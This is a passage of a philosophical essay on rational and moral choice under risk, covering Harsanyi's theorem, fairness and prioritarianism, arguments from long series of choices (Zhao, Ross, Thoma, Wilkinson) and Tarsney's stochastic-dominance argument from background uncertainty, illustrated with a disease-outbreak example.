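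If we know in advance which 400 people B would save, B is better for them and worse for the other 600, so ex ante Pareto no longer decides the matter by itself. But saving one group of 400 is as good as saving any other. According to the axioms, a lottery between equally good outcomes is as good as any of them, so saving a known group is as good as saving a group chosen by lot, which is worse than A. This argument does not require us to measure wellbeing, because each person has only two possible outcomes, but it assumes that drawing lots makes no difference.

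### A fair chance for Bob

Peter Diamond denied this claim in a reply to Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose we have one dose of a medicine that would benefit Ann and Bob equally. We can give it to Ann, or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, so the axioms imply that the toss is as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, since it gives Bob a fair chance. He concluded that general betterness does not satisfy the axioms, though he had no objection to them for one person's choices.

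One can reply that the description of the outcomes omits whether each person had a fair chance. Going without the medicine after losing a fair toss differs from going without it and never having had a chance. Suppose the medicine adds 1 to the value of an outcome and denying Bob a fair chance subtracts 0.2. Giving the dose to Ann is then worth 0.8, while the toss is worth 1 whichever way the coin lands. Preferring the toss is then consistent with the axioms.

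This is the same strategy as adding regret to the outcomes in Allais's choices, and it has its own problems here. Ex ante Pareto holds only if the unfairness is bad *for Bob*, because otherwise two prospects could be equally good for everyone and yet differ in overall value. The theorem also needs a wide range of prospects to compare. Once "losing after a fair toss" is an outcome, we have to evaluate prospects that give Bob this outcome for certain, and it is hard to see what such a prospect would be. In 1990, Broome used Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of expected utility theory, which avoids artificial gambles by keeping possibilities at their actual probabilities. But he found that Harsanyi's theorem holds in that version only under very strong assumptions.

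Other philosophers accept Diamond's objection. As Broome reports, David McCarthy gives up the axioms for general betterness and develops a theory that gives priority to people whose prospects are worse. A simple theory of this kind adds up the square root of each person's *expected* benefit. Giving the dose to Ann then scores 1, while tossing the coin scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41.

None of this helps the official who wants to choose B. If fairness favours drawing lots, then saving 400 people chosen by lot is better than saving a known group of 400. Ex ante Pareto implies that response A is better than saving 400 chosen by lot, and so also better than saving the known group. To deny this, she would have to reject ex ante Pareto or transitivity, or claim that it is better to settle in advance who will live.

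### What do the utilities measure?

When benefits come in degrees, it matters more what the utilities in Harsanyi's sum represent. Harsanyi took his theorem to support *utilitarianism*, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of people's wellbeing, but the theorem is also consistent with *prioritarianism*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, we can give two people five units of wellbeing each, or give ten units to one and none to the other. If utility equals wellbeing, which yields utilitarianism, these outcomes are equally good. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, which yields prioritarianism, the equal outcome scores about 4.47 and the unequal one about 3.16.

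The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had added up the wrong thing, or at least had not shown that it was the right thing. His theorem adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. These rank outcomes for a person in the same order as wellbeing does, but the proof doesn't show that they measure *how much* better one outcome is than another. If the utilities are all positive, for example, someone can propose that wellbeing is the square of utility, which would make Harsanyi's sum a sum of square roots of wellbeing.

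The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1951, four years before Harsanyi published the theorem. Arrow warned that if such utilities had ethical significance, the distribution of income would depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling". Harsanyi answered this kind of worry by saying that utilities express how important various goals are to a person. Broome thinks that in this reply Harsanyi mistakes the technical sense of "utility" for an ordinary one.

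Whatever the utilities measure, Harsanyi's theorem implies that our attitude to inequality between people must match our attitude to risk for one person. If a curved function makes it better to give two people five units each than to give one of them ten, the same function makes it better for one person to have five units for certain than an even chance of ten or nothing. Broome calls this surprising, because inequality between people raises questions of fairness and a risk to one person does not. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used this difference to argue against prioritarianism in 2009, saying that we should weigh one person's possible gains and losses differently from gains and losses to different people. Broome replies that an intuition is not enough, and that anyone who denies the match must say which of the theorem's premises is false. He complains that Otsuka and Voorhoeve seem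 to accept all of them.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism needs one more premise, which Broome calls *Bernoulli's hypothesis* because Daniel Bernoulli seems to have assumed it in 1738. Applied to one person, the hypothesis is that one prospect is better for her than another exactly when it gives her a greater expectation of wellbeing. If this is true, the expectation of wellbeing and the expectation of utility both represent which prospects are better for her. Her wellbeing and utility scales then differ only in their zero and unit, and Harsanyi's sum of utilities becomes a sum of wellbeing.

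Broome doubts that we can just assume Bernoulli's hypothesis. Suppose the goodness of a day is the number of hours you spend thinking about deep problems in philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that an hour for certain is no better for you than an even chance of two hours or none. Quite plausibly, the certain hour is better. Bernoulli gave up neutrality about risks to money but did not ask whether a theory of choice should be neutral about risks to good.

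Broome looks for indirect support in his writings on the theorem. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (1987), he reinterpreted the theorem in terms of good and examined how far it supports its utilitarian-looking conclusion. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he developed an argument about what quantities of good are, which he summarised again in *Lessons from economics*. Perhaps one amount of wellbeing is greater than another if it counts for more when we weigh them against each other. Suppose outcome x is better for Ann than y, y is better for her than z, and y for certain is better for her than an even chance of x or z. Then the possible loss in moving from y to z counts for more than the possible gain in moving from y to x. If a difference in wellbeing is greater because it counts for more, then utility measures wellbeing.

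Broome admits that this argument is weak on its own, since y could be better than the gamble simply because risk is bad. But Harsanyi's theorem shows that the same utilities also determine how gains to Ann weigh against losses to Bob when nothing is uncertain. This double role makes it more plausible that the utilities measure how large the gains and losses are. A prioritarian can still disagree, but she then needs another account of quantities of wellbeing.

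In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992), Broome extended the argument to good at different times. We can repeat the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem with two years of Ann's life in place of two people. Suppose that a prospect is better for her if it is better with respect to each year, and equally good if it is equally good with respect to each. If the axioms hold for each year as well as for her life as a whole, the utility of her life is a sum of utilities for the separate years. Suppose also that the good in her life is the sum of the good in each year. A life with 10 in one year and 0 in the other is then as good as a life with 5 in both. But if the utility of a year were the square root of its good, the second life would have more utility and so would be better. To avoid this contradiction, utility must increase linearly with good. Given the other assumptions,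 anyone who rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis must therefore deny that the good in a life is the sum of the good at each time.

Many people would willingly deny the assumption about separate years. A life that starts badly and improves seems better than one that declines, even if the years contain the same amounts of good. The assumption also implies that an even chance of two good years or two bad ones is as good for Ann as a coin toss to decide which of the two years will be good, though the coin toss guarantees her one good year. With different people, we could object that nobody benefits from such a guarantee, but here Ann does. The argument from times thus depends on a stronger assumption than ex ante Pareto, though it shows how much someone has to give up to reject Bernoulli's hypothesis.

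Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention another reason for the hypothesis. Together with impartiality, Harsanyi's premises imply that the same attitude to risk in wellbeing is correct for everybody. If there has to be a single attitude, neutrality seems less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. This might persuade someone who was undecided, but it could equally lead her to doubt the premises, since people who differ in how much risk they accept don't all seem to be mistaken about their own good.

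Prioritarians could instead keep Bernoulli's hypothesis and reject ex ante Pareto, as Wlodek Rabinowicz recommends in *Prioritarianism for prospects*. On his view, a prospect's value for a person is her expected wellbeing, but morality gives extra weight to the possibility that she will be badly off. A prospect could then be better for everyone it affects and still be worse overall.

### Is there a fact about the scale?

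Sen and Weymark's objection assumes that wellbeing already has a definite scale, which utility might not match. Hilary Greaves questions this in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves compares "wellbeing" with "big" as movers might use it of cubic boxes. The movers all agree which of two boxes is bigger. But if someone asks whether a box twice as big needs a door twice as wide, there is no answer, because "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Greaves thinks "wellbeing" was probably indeterminate in a similar way, at least before the 1940s. People agreed on many comparisons, for instance that $100 does more for someone who can barely afford food than for someone who is comfortable. Such platitudes presuppose some cardinal scale, but there are too few of them to determine which one.

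If so, Harsanyi did not confuse utility with an independent quantity called wellbeing. On Greaves's reading, he made a vague term precise, as a physicist might decide to use "mass" to mean rest mass, and then proved that utilitarianism is true in the new sense if his premises hold. The dispute with Sen and Weymark becomes a "semantic storm in a teacup". Broome similarly suggests that we may use Bernoulli's hypothesis to define quantities of good if we don't already have a clear notion of them.

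How plausible this is depends on whether there are other good ways to measure wellbeing. Greaves considers several. If wellbeing is pleasure, we could count the distinguishable levels of pleasure between two states, or measure whatever in the brain underlies it, such as how often certain neurons fire. But there is no reason to think these physical quantities would match how much a change *matters* to someone, whereas a scale based on good and bad gambles is at least connected with that. She tentatively concludes that the old word either already referred to a scale that agrees with utility or was indeterminate between such a scale and others.

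Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a rival that does not require wellbeing to be pleasure. We could rank *changes* between outcomes directly, judging for example that moving from z to y is as great an improvement as moving from y to x. If such judgements satisfy certain conditions, they produce a cardinal scale without any mention of risk. Sen had something close to this in mind, since he said his numbers came from introspection about the size of the gaps. But it is hard to know whether we can make these judgements with any precision, or whether we covertly imagine a gamble or a choice between two people when we try. Sen and Weymark's question is a real one if we can make them, but otherwise Greaves's diagnosis seems right.

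### A defined function or an independent one

Morality could therefore supply a value function in two ways. In the first, we define the function from the moral ranking of prospects, choosing its numbers so that the better prospect has the higher expected value. That the better prospect maximises expected value is then true by construction and needs no further argument. This resembles the tautology about preferences that troubled Dreier, but a person can fail to maximise this function, because it does not come from her preferences.

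This approach still needs a premise that connects goodness with obligation. As Vallentyne notes, Broome defends a theory of which acts are better and leaves open whether people must always choose the best one. If saving 400 people for certain were better than an even chance of saving 1,000, the defined function would give 400 a value above one half, and maximising its expectation would require response B. In the disease case, ex ante Pareto and the assumption that each survival is equally good rule out that ranking.

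In the second case, we have the scale of good before we compare any prospects. The scale might come from direct judgements about the size of improvements, or from a theory on which good consists of something countable. Bernoulli's hypothesis is that a prospect is better when it has the greater expectation on this scale. This is then a substantive claim that could be false, and Broome's example of the hours of philosophy is a reason to doubt it.

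Suppose a patient can either have five more good years for certain or take a treatment with an even chance of ten good years or immediate death, and that the certain five years are better for her. On the first approach, it follows that five years are more than half as good as ten, and she maximises expected good by refusing the treatment. If good is instead proportional to the number of good years, the two options have the same expected good, and refusing is better only because caution about her good is correct. Ex ante Pareto does not settle which description is right, since only one person is involved. Someone who believes in an independent scale, and who thinks that morality requires neutrality about risk on it, needs another argument against the patient's caution.

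## The argument from long series of choices

Even if good has an independent scale, on which each life saved adds the same amount, there is still the question of whether the official should maximise expected value on that scale or accept a lower average for less risk. In a 1991 paper on consequentialism, Frank Jackson called maximising expected value "the obvious answer". Zhao quotes this remark and objects that the answer has many rivals, and that calling it obvious is no argument against the cautious ones. He grants, at least provisionally, that some caution is permissible, but tries to show that nearly all cautious people should still choose as if they were risk-neutral, because each of their choices belongs to a long series.

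### A hundred outbreaks

Suppose that 100 cities face the disease case, and that response A succeeds or fails independently in each. If every city chooses B, 40,000 people survive. If every city chooses A, the expected number of survivors is 50,000. One could appeal to the law of large numbers, which implies that as the number of cities choosing A grows, the average number saved per city approaches 500 with probability 1.

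The law does not guarantee that A will do better over any finite series. All 100 responses could fail. Zhao puts the chance that A leads to a worse outcome than B at 2.8 per cent, but this figure appears to include ties. The chance that fewer than 40 responses succeed, so that A saves fewer people than B, is about 1.8 per cent. The chance that exactly 40 succeed, so that both policies save 40,000 people, is a further 1.1 per cent.

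Both figures are small, but Zhao thinks it might beg the question to tell a cautious person that the bad outcome is improbable, since she may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. An infinite series would not help, because even then a probability of 1 falls short of certainty, and it is unclear why an infinite series should matter to someone who has one decision to make. The same doubt applies to 100 repetitions, because most officials will never see a second outbreak like this one.

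Zhao therefore changes the appeal to ask which series of choices a cautious person would prefer *by her own standards*, however heavily she weighs the small chance of disaster. He also replaces the single recurring choice with the varied risky choices that a person makes over a lifetime, or that everyone makes together.

### Why caution fades

The argument is simplest when the choices are identical. Over n outbreaks, A saves on average 100n more lives than B. The *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance of a result from its average, is 500 lives for a single use of A. Over n outbreaks it grows only to 500√n, because independent successes and failures partly cancel.

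| Outbreaks | Average lead of A | Standard deviation | Chance that A saves fewer than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 50% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 11% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 | about 0.002% |

The total risk increases down the table, since the standard deviation rises from 500 lives to 10,000. But the lead increases faster.

How long the series must be before a cautious official prefers A depends on the kind of caution. An official who maximises the expected square root of the total number saved prefers B for one or two outbreaks but A for three. An official who applies the risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p² to the total prefers A once there are eight. Both officials, as before, value a single use of A at 250 certain rescues. For 100 outbreaks, the risk-weighted official considers A as good as saving about 47,200 people for certain, which is more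 than the 40,000 that B would save. Someone who looks only at the worst possible outcome never switches to A, because it might save nobody in a series of any length.

Economists have argued about this pattern since Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take 100 such bets. According to Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?*, the 100 bets together have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Samuelson nevertheless proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series.

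The proof depends on the condition about wealth. The official who takes square roots does not satisfy the corresponding condition about lives, because she would choose A in a single outbreak if she had already saved more than 225 people. The risk-weighted official avoids the proof's conclusion for a different reason. Stefánsson shows that the strongest version of Samuelson's reasoning needs a dominance principle: if you would rather not add a bet to a package whatever the package's result, you should prefer the package without the bet. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes can reject this principle, because the added bet may offset losses elsewhere in the package.

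### Ross's theorem

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a long series of favourable bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Zhao relies on a version of Ross's theorem. Take a series of independent bets, each with a positive expectation, and suppose that the series is well-behaved in a sense that rules out, for example, one bet whose stakes exceed all the others combined. Then an expected utility maximiser will prefer the whole series to the status quo once it is long enough, provided that her utility function U satisfies

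U(x)eᵃˣ → 0 as x → −∞, for every a > 0.

Her utility must fall more slowly than any exponential function as losses grow. The probability of a large loss over n bets shrinks roughly exponentially with n. If the disutility of large losses grows more slowly than their probability shrinks, the gains eventually outweigh them. In *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, Hammarlid (2002) describes the proof of a related theorem as a competition between these two rates.

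The condition excludes functions such as U(x) = −e^(−ax), because a person with such a function can reject a favourable bet however often it is repeated. Zhao calls such people "extraordinarily risk-averse". In one of his examples, the utility of gaining x dollars is −4^(−x), so the person would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10, a preference few people have.

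Ross's theorem compares a series of bets with doing nothing, whereas the official must choose between two series. Zhao therefore combines each pair of options into a single bet, whose outcome is whatever A yields minus whatever B yields. In the disease case, this bet gains 600 lives or loses 400 with equal probability. It has a positive expectation, so by the theorem the official accepts a long enough series of such bets. Zhao infers that the official prefers always choosing A to always choosing B.

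This inference can fail. Suppose an official's utility for saving x people is 1 − e^(−x/1,000) when x is zero or more, and falls linearly as x drops below zero. He satisfies Zhao's condition, which concerns only large losses. In a single outbreak, he considers A as good as saving 380 people for certain, so he is less cautious than the two officials who put it at 250. But nobody can save fewer than zero people, so only the exponential part of his function applies. With an exponential function, the certain amount equivalent to a series of independent prospects is the sum of the amounts equivalent to each. He therefore values a series of n risky responses the same as 380n certain rescues, which is less than 400n, so he prefers B in a series of any length.

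Zhao could exclude exponential functions for gains as well. Calling this official extraordinary has some justification, since he would rather save 5,000 people for certain than have a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of saving none. But his attitude looks moderate in the disease case itself, so we can't tell whether the argument applies to someone from their caution in an ordinary choice.

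Wilkinson's theorem in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares two repeated options directly. It requires *absolute risk aversion*, a measure of how sharply the utility function bends at each level of value, to strictly rise or strictly fall as value increases. This condition is also too weak, because the function −e^(−x/1,000) − e^(−x/500) has strictly falling absolute risk aversion but favours B in every series of outbreaks.

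The logarithm causes a similar problem, although Zhao lists it with the square root as a less extreme form of caution than looking only at the worst outcome. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and A might save nobody, an official who maximises the expected logarithm of the number saved will always choose B. She can avoid this by adding one to the number before taking the logarithm, but that seems a small change for a moral obligation to depend on. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found the same kind of effect with money. For one common utility function, on which losing everything is infinitely bad, a person needs $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept it eleven times, since she could lose $1,100 over the eleven bets.

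### Judging a choice by its series

A cautious official who prefers the risky series could still deny that she must choose A today, because today's outbreak is a single choice and in single choices she prefers B. Zhao thinks we should instead evaluate choices *indirectly*, by first finding the best series and then making the choice that belongs to it.

For one person's choices over time, he relies on *resolute choice*, a principle that Edward McClennen developed in 1990. A resolute person picks the plan with the best overall prospect and carries it out, even when she would prefer something else on some occasion. The main rival is *sophisticated choice*, in which she predicts her later choices and picks the best current option given those predictions. Suppose the risk-weighted official faces 100 outbreaks and uses sophisticated choice. She expects to choose B in the last outbreak, when no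 other choices remain. That adds a certain 400 rescues whatever she does in the 99th, so she chooses B there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. She saves 40,000 people, although she could have carried out a plan that she values at 47,200.

Zhao sees this as a kind of irrationality. His opponent can ask why the official should still follow the plan when only one outbreak remains and the plan no longer has the better prospect in her own view. Zhao answers that someone who thinks of herself as a single agent over time must let her long-term preferences govern her momentary ones, as when she exercises for her health. But skipping exercise usually harms a person's later self, whereas when the official chooses B in her last outbreak, no later choices remain for the plan to benefit.

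Resolute choice also need not recommend maximising expected value every time. If the official who takes square roots learns the result of each outbreak before the next, she has a better plan than always choosing A. She should choose A every time, except that if she has saved nobody before the last outbreak, she should choose B in that one. Over 100 outbreaks, this exception almost never applies, but over three it applies a quarter of the time.

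Zhao accepts that an official near retirement may have too few choices left for the argument to work. A young official could then owe 1,000 patients response A, while an old one could owe the same patients response B. He replies that past commitments such as promises also affect what we should do, and that anyone who still finds the result strange may take it as a reason to reject risk aversion. One could equally take the result as a reason to reject resolute choice.

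### Series that other people complete

The series becomes much longer if it includes everyone's decisions. Zhao appeals to a form of *rule consequentialism*, on which a person should follow the rule that would yield the best prospect if everyone followed it. An official might object that she can't make other officials follow the rule. According to Zhao, if she chooses B while endorsing a general policy of choosing A, she makes an exception for herself without grounds, and so fails to treat other people as her equals.

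Whether a cautious official needs this argument depends on what she is cautious about. Suppose each official cares about the total number of people saved in all the cities. If one other official chooses B and so saves 400 people, the official who takes square roots prefers A in her own city. The risk-weighted official prefers A once two others choose it, because their results are uncertain and hers may offset them. But if the risk-weighted official expects everyone else to choose B, she will choose B too. A group of such officials can therefore all choose B even though they think this worse than all choosing A, and a shared rule would help them avoid that. If an official is instead cautious about the people in her own city, she does not prefer the risky general policy, so Zhao's charge that she makes an exception for herself does not apply.

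The argument also assumes that the risks are independent. If a single unknown fact about the disease determines whether A works everywhere, then 100 uses of A save either 100,000 people or none, and anyone who prefers B in one city has the same reason to prefer it in all of them. Full independence isn't necessary, as long as large departures from the average become improbable quickly enough as the series grows. Hammarlid extends his theorem to some dependent bets, including a game in which each result affects the odds of the next and the player sometimes faces a round with a negative expectation.

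A choice with much higher stakes than the others is a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose that, besides the 100 outbreaks, the official faces one in which a million people are ill. There the risky response has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, and the safe response saves 400,000. If she takes the risk in all the smaller outbreaks, the expected square root of the total number saved is about 624 with the risky response in the large one and 671 with the safe response. She would prefer the risk in the large outbreak only if there were more than about 450 smaller ones. Zhao's requirement that the series be well-behaved excludes such cases, and he accepts that the argument does not cover them. The charity contestant may be another example, since few people make many other choices with hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake.

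### Can risk aversion survive?

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, uses similar reasoning against Buchak's theory. Buchak's formula seems to vindicate Samuelson's colleague. With r(p) = p² and utility linear in money, one bet scores −100 + ¼ × 300 = −25, so he refuses it, but he accepts any series of three or more. Thoma points out that he will face many comparable risks in his life, such as how to invest his savings or whether to take an unreliable train. On a common view of rationality, he should try to choose as he would if he considered all these decisions together. If he is also resolute, he should accept the single bet after all. The theory then fails to justify the ordinary caution that made it attractive, and for small stakes it recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility theory.

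Defenders of Buchak's theory could let people frame their decisions more narrowly or be less resolute. Thoma replies that the same risk function would then permit almost any pattern of choices, so it would neither guide a person nor describe a stable attitude to risk. Her conclusion is weaker than Zhao's in one respect, because risk-weighted choices converge on maximising expected *utility*, which need not be the same as maximising expected value.

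Most of Wilkinson's objections to these arguments apply even if we accept resolute choice. He denies the premise that cautious theories agree with expected value theory in nearly all practical cases. He also rejects Thoma's claim that a theory which agrees with its rival about small stakes is no real alternative to it. Moral theories matter most when the stakes are high, and Wilkinson gives as examples Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to develop new breeds of wheat. Two theories that disagree about such decisions differ in an important way, even if they agree about everything else.

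He also counts cases in which the options have equal expected value. A cautious person will prefer the safer option however often the choice recurs, while expected value theory ranks them equally. This difference does not help someone who wants to show that caution is permissible where expected value theory forbids it, because expected value theory permits either option in a tie.

Wilkinson's more damaging point is that the series may have to be thousands of choices long for the argument to work. Suppose a donor can pay for surgery that will certainly cure one person of blindness, or fund lobbying that has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people, an expectation of 1.01 cures. Wilkinson calculates that someone who maximises the expected square root of the number cured prefers the surgery in any series of up to 2,540 such choices. Someone who maximises the expected logarithm of one plus the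 number cured prefers the lobbying only when the series reaches about 5,060 choices.

Wilkinson says that eleven choices are enough under the risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p², but this is a mistake that understates his case. The chance of at least one success in eleven attempts is about 10.5 per cent, which the formula reduces to a weight of about 1.1 per cent. Eleven attempts at lobbying score about 1.1, against 11 for the surgery. The lobbying overtakes the surgery only after about 320,000 choices. The number of choices required grows with the square of the ratio between the spread of the risky option and its average lead. That ratio is 5 in the disease case and about 1,000 here.

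A donor who makes a few hundred gifts of this kind may therefore prefer the safe charity every time without being extraordinarily cautious. Larger risks elsewhere in her life could shorten the series that the argument requires, as Wilkinson grants for choices in a varied sequence. But for a decision like Truman's, the other risks in one life are too small to make much difference. Zhao could widen the series to include everyone's decisions, but that helps only if enough of them have comparable stakes.

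## Arguments from background uncertainty and correlated choices

A decision like Truman's is not part of a long series of comparable decisions, but whoever makes it lives in a large world and knows little about most of it. Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson each argue that such facts leave little room for caution even in a single choice. Tarsney appeals to our uncertainty about how much value the world contains apart from what we do, and Wilkinson to the many other people who may be making similar choices. Neither assumes that we should be risk-neutral, yet both reach nearly the same verdicts as expected value theory.

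### Stochastic dominance

One prospect *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. In symbols, O dominates P when

Pr(O ≥ v) ≥ Pr(P ≥ v) for every value v,

with a strict inequality for at least one v. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets on a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads, the other pays $2 on tails, and otherwise they pay nothing. If the coin lands heads, the first ticket does better. But the second gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a greater chance of winning at least $2, so it dominates.

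Almost every theory of choice under risk forbids choosing a dominated option. Expected utility theory does so for any utility function that increases with value, and Buchak's theory does so as long as it gives some weight to every improvement in probability. If only the outcomes and their probabilities matter, we can treat the second ticket as if it paid its $2 on heads, and then it would do at least as well as the first however the coin landed.

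Some philosophers dispute the rule when outcomes are hard to compare. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two envelopes contains an army job and which contains a church job, and the left envelope also contains $500. The left envelope dominates the right one. Yet however the coin landed, you may have no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss this problem, known as opaque sweetening, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. It does not affect the official in the disease case, because she can compare all her outcomes.

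Tarsney makes the much bolder proposal that an option is rationally permissible exactly when no available option dominates it. On its own, this rule is very permissive. In the disease case, A is more likely to save at least 1,000 people and B is more likely to save at least 400, so neither dominates. The official could even prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 people to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to leave such options unranked, and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Tarsney's main result is that dominance ranks many more options once we include the official's uncertainty about the rest of the world.

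### Adding the rest of the world

Tarsney treats the value of an outcome as the sum of a *simple payoff*, which comes from the chosen option, and a *background payoff*, which does not depend on the choice. For someone choosing a pension fund, the background payoff is everything else she will own when she retires. For someone who cares about the total value in the world, the background payoff is all the value that exists regardless of what she does. Tarsney assumes that the two payoffs are probabilistically independent.

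Considered alone, a gamble that gains 1.5 or loses 1 with equal probability does not dominate a sure 0, because it might leave you below 0. Suppose an uncertain background W is added to both options, and let v be any level your total might reach. If you win, the gamble lifts your total to v or above when W lies between v − 1.5 and v. If you lose, it drops your total below v when W lies between v and v + 1. The gamble therefore raises your chance of reaching v if W is more likely to be in the first interval than in the second. Since the first is one and a half times as long, this fails only where the probability density of W falls steeply towards lower values.

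Suppose that W has a *Laplace distribution*, with density (1/2b)e^(−|w|/b). This has a peak at 0 and declines exponentially on both sides. The scale b measures its spread, and half the probability lies within about 0.7b of the peak. Far below the peak, the chance that W is at most v is ½e^(v/b), and taking the gamble multiplies this chance by

½e^(1/b) + ½e^(−1.5/b),

which is the average of e^(−gain/b). If this average is greater than 1, the gamble makes very low totals more likely, so it cannot dominate. A theorem by Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, implies that a gamble with a positive expectation does dominate if the average is at most 1. With b = 10 the average is about 0.98, and with b = 1 it is about 1.47.

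| Scale of background | Level | Chance of reaching it without the gamble | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 10 | −20 | 93.23% | 93.35% |
| b = 10 | 0 | 50% | 51.10% |
| b = 10 | 20 | 6.77% | 6.99% |
| b = 1 | −2 | 93.23% | 90.05% |
| b = 1 | 0 | 50% | 53.62% |
| b = 1 | 2 | 6.77% | 16.41% |

The gamble begins to dominate at a background scale of about 3.04. The official faces the same gamble at 400 times the size, since response A gains 600 lives or loses 400 compared with B. So if she counts every life equally and her background has a Laplace distribution, A dominates B once the distribution's scale, b, exceeds about 1,216 lives. At that threshold, she gives only even odds that the background is within about 840 lives of her best guess. Any cautious rule that respects dominance requires A if she is more uncertain than that.

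Unlike Zhao's argument, this one requires no series of choices. It also covers the exponential kind of caution that can survive any series. An official who maximises the expectation of −e^(−x/1,000) prefers B no matter how much value she knows the rest of the world contains. But if b is above 1,216, her expected utility is minus infinity under both responses, so her formula no longer ranks them, though dominance still favours A. Mu and colleagues give this infinite expectation as the reason such functions are not counterexamples to their theorem.

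### How uncertain the background must be

Tarsney proves a more general result that covers other background distributions too. It compares two options' chances of reaching each payoff level. The first option's total lead is the difference between these chances, summed over all the levels that it is more likely to reach. The second option's total lead is defined in the same way. The first option dominates if the ratio of its total lead to the second's is greater than the largest factor by which the background density changes over an interval as long as the range of simple payoffs. For the gamble above, the total leads are 0.75 and 0.5, so the ratio is 1.5. The range is 2.5, and a Laplace density changes by a factor of up to e^(2.5/b) over an interval of that length. This factor is below 1.5 when b is greater than about 6.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the gamble already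 dominates when b is 3.04.

The result is useful when the background has what Tarsney calls *large tails*, meaning that there is a limit to how fast the density changes relative to its size. If we stretch such a distribution far enough, an option with a greater expectation will always dominate. A normal distribution does not have large tails, because its density falls by ever larger factors away from the centre. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently discovered that background risk can turn a greater expectation into dominance. They also found that the background must have thick tails, but can otherwise be almost indistinguishable from a normal distribution.

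Tarsney gives several reasons to think that our uncertainty about the world's total value has large tails. Otherwise, as we considered more extreme totals, our confidence in one total relative to another one unit further out would have to grow without limit, and nobody has evidence for such fine distinctions. The size of the universe is also very uncertain. One prior that cosmologists have proposed gives its volume V a density proportional to V^(−5/3), which declines much more slowly than an exponential. And if we give some credence to a distribution with thick tails, our overall distribution also has thick tails.

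This last argument is hard to resist, but the spread of the background could still be narrow. To argue that it is wide, Tarsney points out that about 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, and that we can't even say whether welfare on Earth has been positive on average. Compared with this uncertainty, 1,216 lives is tiny. A more serious difficulty is that the universe may contain infinite value, in which case the sums in his argument no longer make sense. He says little about this, except that infinite worlds cause at least as much trouble for expected values.

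### Why long shots stay optional

An option that makes a difference with probability p can raise the chance that total value reaches any given level by at most p. Saving 400 people for certain raises that chance by the probability that the background value falls short of the level by no more than 400 lives. If that probability exceeds p for some level, the riskier option cannot stochastically dominate saving the 400, however many lives it might save.

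Suppose the official had a one in a million chance of saving a billion people. The expectation is 1,000 lives, twice that of response A. But this option dominates saving 400 for certain only if b is at least about 450 million. Tarsney estimates that the lowest probability at which a long shot can dominate is roughly the sure payoff divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If the sure option saves 10 people and that width is a billion lives, nobody has to take a long shot with a probability much below one in 100 million.

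Tarsney thinks some long shots are required. If the middle half of the background distribution spans much more than 10¹¹ lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of securing an astronomically good future probably dominates saving 100 people. He accepts this result because he considers the case for respecting dominance much stronger than our intuitions about such gambles.

### May the official ignore the background?

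What counts as background depends on what the official cares about. If she wants the whole world to go well, the background includes every life she can't affect. If she cares only about her own city, the background is smaller, though the welfare of a large city could still be uncertain by far more than 1,216 lives. If she is cautious about the number of people *she* saves, there is no background to add, and dominance leaves B permissible. But that caution would protect her own record of achievement, and a patient has no reason to care whether she or someone else saves a life.

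The independence assumption also restricts which uncertainty counts as background. Suppose the official is unsure how much value a typical life contains. This makes her unsure of the world's total value, but it also affects the value of her own rescues, so she can't treat it as independent background. She can count uncertainty about how many other people exist, if she could learn nothing from that number about the lives at stake in the outbreak.

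People often ignore background risk when money is at stake. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of clients of a US bank whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, in which 71 per cent rejected a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. If their other wealth had a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $7,785, accepting would have dominated rejecting. An investor with $100,000 in a stock index fund faces about twice that standard deviation over a year. Mu and colleagues conclude that theories which respect dominance can explain such refusals only if people evaluate risks in isolation, which economists call *narrow framing*. The survey describes how people choose, so it is not evidence that narrow framing is rational.

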